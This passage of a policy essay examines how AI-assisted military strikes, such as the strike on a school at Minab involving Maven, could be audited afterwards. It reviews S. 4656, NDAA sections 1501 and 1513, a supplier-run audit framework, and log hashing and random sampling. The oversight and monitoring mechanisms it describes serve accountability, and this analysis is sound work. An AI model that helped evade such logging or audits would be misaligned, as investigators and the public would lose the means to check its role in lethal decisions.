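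S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), is the bill that deals most directly with after-action reviews. Kirsten Gillibrand, who later led the senators' July letter about Minab, introduced it on 2 June. It classes software that fuses intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations as "high-consequence". Before the military could deploy such software, an under secretary of defense or someone at least as senior would have to confirm in writing that the department had met a list of conditions. One is that the department can log and audit what the software does, and keeps records that would let overseers and investigators review a strike afterwards.

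Enacting that clause alone would help future investigators a great deal. But the clause does not specify what the log must contain, how long the military must keep it or who may read it, and the conditions apply only "as appropriate to the application". The department could decide to save only a list of outputs, and not what the officer saw. The bill also doesn't create an outside auditor. It would require the secretary to notify the two armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a category of high-consequence AI, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

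Another part of the bill covers frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models that the secretary designates as important to national security. Suppliers would have to report some incidents, such as stolen models or tampered training data, within 72 hours, and others, such as newly discovered vulnerabilities or dangerous behaviour, within seven days. The secretary would then have a week to notify Congress. These rules would probably not cover a strike in which the model worked normally and passed on an outdated label. The secretary could add such a strike to the list of reportable incidents, but would have little incentive to.

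The House has taken up related measures in its annual defence bill. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as drafted in May 2026, would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 (its policy on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action) and related policies. The revised policies would have to cover software that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development, and set requirements for auditability and traceability. The section would not require the Pentagon to stop using any system in the meantime.

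In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said this would be a "big change". Planning used to involve many people with different expertise, who checked one another's work. Clark said that AI may consider the same factors, but that it is almost impossible to find out how it reached a decision. If software replaces some of those people, fewer are left to check the plan or to testify about how it was made, and the log has to make up for both losses.

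Section 1501 of the same draft may be more useful to investigators. It would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents in the department, with protection for people who report in good faith and a way to obtain "relevant logs, system data, and model information". An incident would include any event in which an AI system "causes unintended operational, safety, or security harm". Lawyers could dispute whether Maven *caused* harm by repeating somebody else's error. The programme borrows from safety reporting and, like an Air Force safety board, would be internal. The public would see at most a yearly unclassified summary of trends.

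Section 1513 was still in the defence bill when the House committee approved it in June, according to JED's *House Armed Services Committee Approves FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). S. 4656 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or add its text to another bill.

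The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) complained that the House draft had no clear standards for testing and deploying advanced AI. In a separate paper, ARI proposes that suppliers document a system's training data, tests and known failure modes before they win a contract. An investigator could check that document years later to see whether a fault was already known, but it would not describe any particular strike.

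### Audit by the supplier

A company could also write an audit into its contract without waiting for Congress. The most detailed public proposal is *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a former Google DeepMind employee. It would bar a company's AI from systems that select and attack targets unless a person exercises independent judgement over each attack. A neutral auditor acceptable to both the company and the government would check compliance.

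A seven-member review body inside the company would examine contracts. Two or three members would hold top-secret clearances, read the classified details, and give their colleagues an unclassified summary. If the others doubted it, they could ask another cleared person, possibly from outside, for a second summary. For targeting uses, the company would have to keep a network connection that let it monitor the system and suspend service within 72 hours. It would not supply models for targeting on networks it could not reach.

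The second summary is a good idea that a public auditor could copy. Other parts look optimistic. The framework treats the cleared members' summaries as the company's own work, which the government cannot classify. But people who summarise secret files normally have to apply the files' classification to their summaries, and the government would probably insist on it. The drafter evidently saw this risk, since the framework provides lawyers for a member caught in such a dispute.

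It would also publish very little. The company would tell its AI employees each year how often leaders had overruled the review body, but legal privilege would keep the findings confidential. The framework presents this as an advantage because plaintiffs could not obtain the findings, though a bereaved family might disagree.

According to the framework, no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable. When Anthropic objected to its contract terms, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and signed with OpenAI. A supplier that demanded continuous monitoring of targeting work could expect similar treatment, unless its competitors demanded the same.

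In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer made a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. Just Security reports that the officer said a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. The declaration doesn't connect Grok with any particular target, but the department evidently can describe an AI model's part in a campaign publicly when it has a reason to.

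| Proposal | Would it reach a past strike? |
|---|---|
| Deeks's framework law | Probably not; it governs approval and reporting of future uses |
| S. 4656 | Barely; its logging rule applies before deployment |
| House section 1513 | No; it sets policy for later use |
| House section 1501 | Possibly, if someone reports the strike as an AI incident |
| Supplier audit | Only if the supplier kept data from the time |
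| Cleared external auditor | Yes, if the law covers old strikes and the records survive |

Congress could give an auditor power over old files. The Constitution bans retroactive punishment, but letting someone read a file punishes nobody.

### Objections

Letting a few outside auditors read a target file that is already widely shared adds little risk of a leak, which is the usual worry about outsiders. The auditors can also work in the military's secure rooms and leave their notes there. For a compartment that very few people can access, it may make sense to admit one auditor without staff.

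Capture is probably the greater danger. Auditors who spend years with the same officers will depend on them for explanations, start to share their assumptions and worry about losing their own clearances. They may then stop asking for things they expect the military to refuse. A single long term, a budget set by Congress and a right for each board member to publish a dissent would help. The XKeyscore criticism carried more weight because one of the critics was a board member who had seen the secret material.

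Outside reviews can be slow. Vetting the Hawija commission and finding it a secure office took until spring 2021. A standing auditor would already have cleared staff and a secure office when a strike went wrong. The law could also set a deadline, such as 60 days, for a basic account of the facts, with an explanation of the causes to follow. The American inquiry into Iran Air 655 took less than 60 days, even though it had to work with data on magnetic tape.

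Commanders also fear reviewers who have unlimited time to criticise a decision made in seconds. This is a fair complaint about some reviews. A good log helps commanders because it separates what was on the screen from what was only in the database. The auditor should have no say before a strike and no power to punish after it. Some commanders might still become too cautious and let a real missile launcher escape, and nobody can say in advance how often. But many targets in the Iran campaign were fixed sites on lists compiled over decades, and for those, people made the relevant decisions at a desk, long before there was any time pressure.

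The hardest objection to answer is that an auditor's independence could lend credibility to a mistaken finding. Suppose a respected auditor sees an incomplete log and wrongly announces that software played no part in a strike. Newspapers would drop the question, and outsiders could not check the finding any better than they can check General Garrett's secret report on Baghuz.

The auditor can at least give outsiders something to test. The auditor's report could list the records the auditor requested and show which ones it received. A computer can also reduce a log to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one letter of the log. If the military gave the auditor a hash of each day's logs, the auditor could publish it without revealing a target. Anyone with permission to read the log could later confirm that nobody had changed it since that day. The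 hash would not show that the log was complete or true when it was made.

A standing auditor could check whether strike files were complete by drawing some at random, before anyone had complained about a strike. If 5 per cent of a campaign's files had no usable log, an auditor who checked 59 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). A small staff could do this in a few weeks and catch poor record-keeping while there was still time to fix it.

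### An auditor at Minab

Suppose Congress adopts a fairly strong design for the auditor. The auditor works in an office like GAO, with engineers who already hold clearances, and only Congress can remove the auditor. Agencies must hand over records on request. If they refuse, they must explain why to Congress within 14 days. The Pentagon can cut secrets from the public report, but must state the legal ground for each cut. The law covers strikes since January 2026.

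The auditor would start with the records outsiders lack: the school's entry in the target database and its edit history, the alert log, any request to vet the target, and the interviews that Central Command reportedly locked down.

The auditor would next check Maven's log for the building. If the log is complete, they could say with some confidence whether the software made the error, passed it on or failed to catch it. They could explain all this in a public version of two or three pages, without satellite images.

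The audit could still fail at several points. President Trump would have to sign the law, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his veto. The executive branch could then revoke the engineers' clearances, or withhold the database history on the grounds that it is foreign intelligence, in which case the auditor could not sue to get it. If some of the planning took place in a special access programme, the auditor might not know to ask for it. The law could require the department to list every relevant programme, but the auditor would have to trust that the list was complete.

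American and Israeli forces fought the war together, so the target folder could contain Israeli intelligence, though nothing public suggests that it does. If it did, the American auditor might be able to read it, but could not publish it without Israel's consent or question the Israeli analyst who wrote it. Iran would control access to the site, the missile fragments and most of the witnesses.

The hardest obstacle is that the evidence may not exist, which no clearance can fix. Central Command may not have saved what its officers saw, and the department may not have kept the versions of Claude, Grok and the other models that were running inside Maven that week. In that case, the auditor could establish how the old label survived in the database and who ignored the alerts, but not what the software did with the label on the way to the missile crews. The auditor could still tell the public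 that nobody had kept this evidence, which is more than the public knows now.
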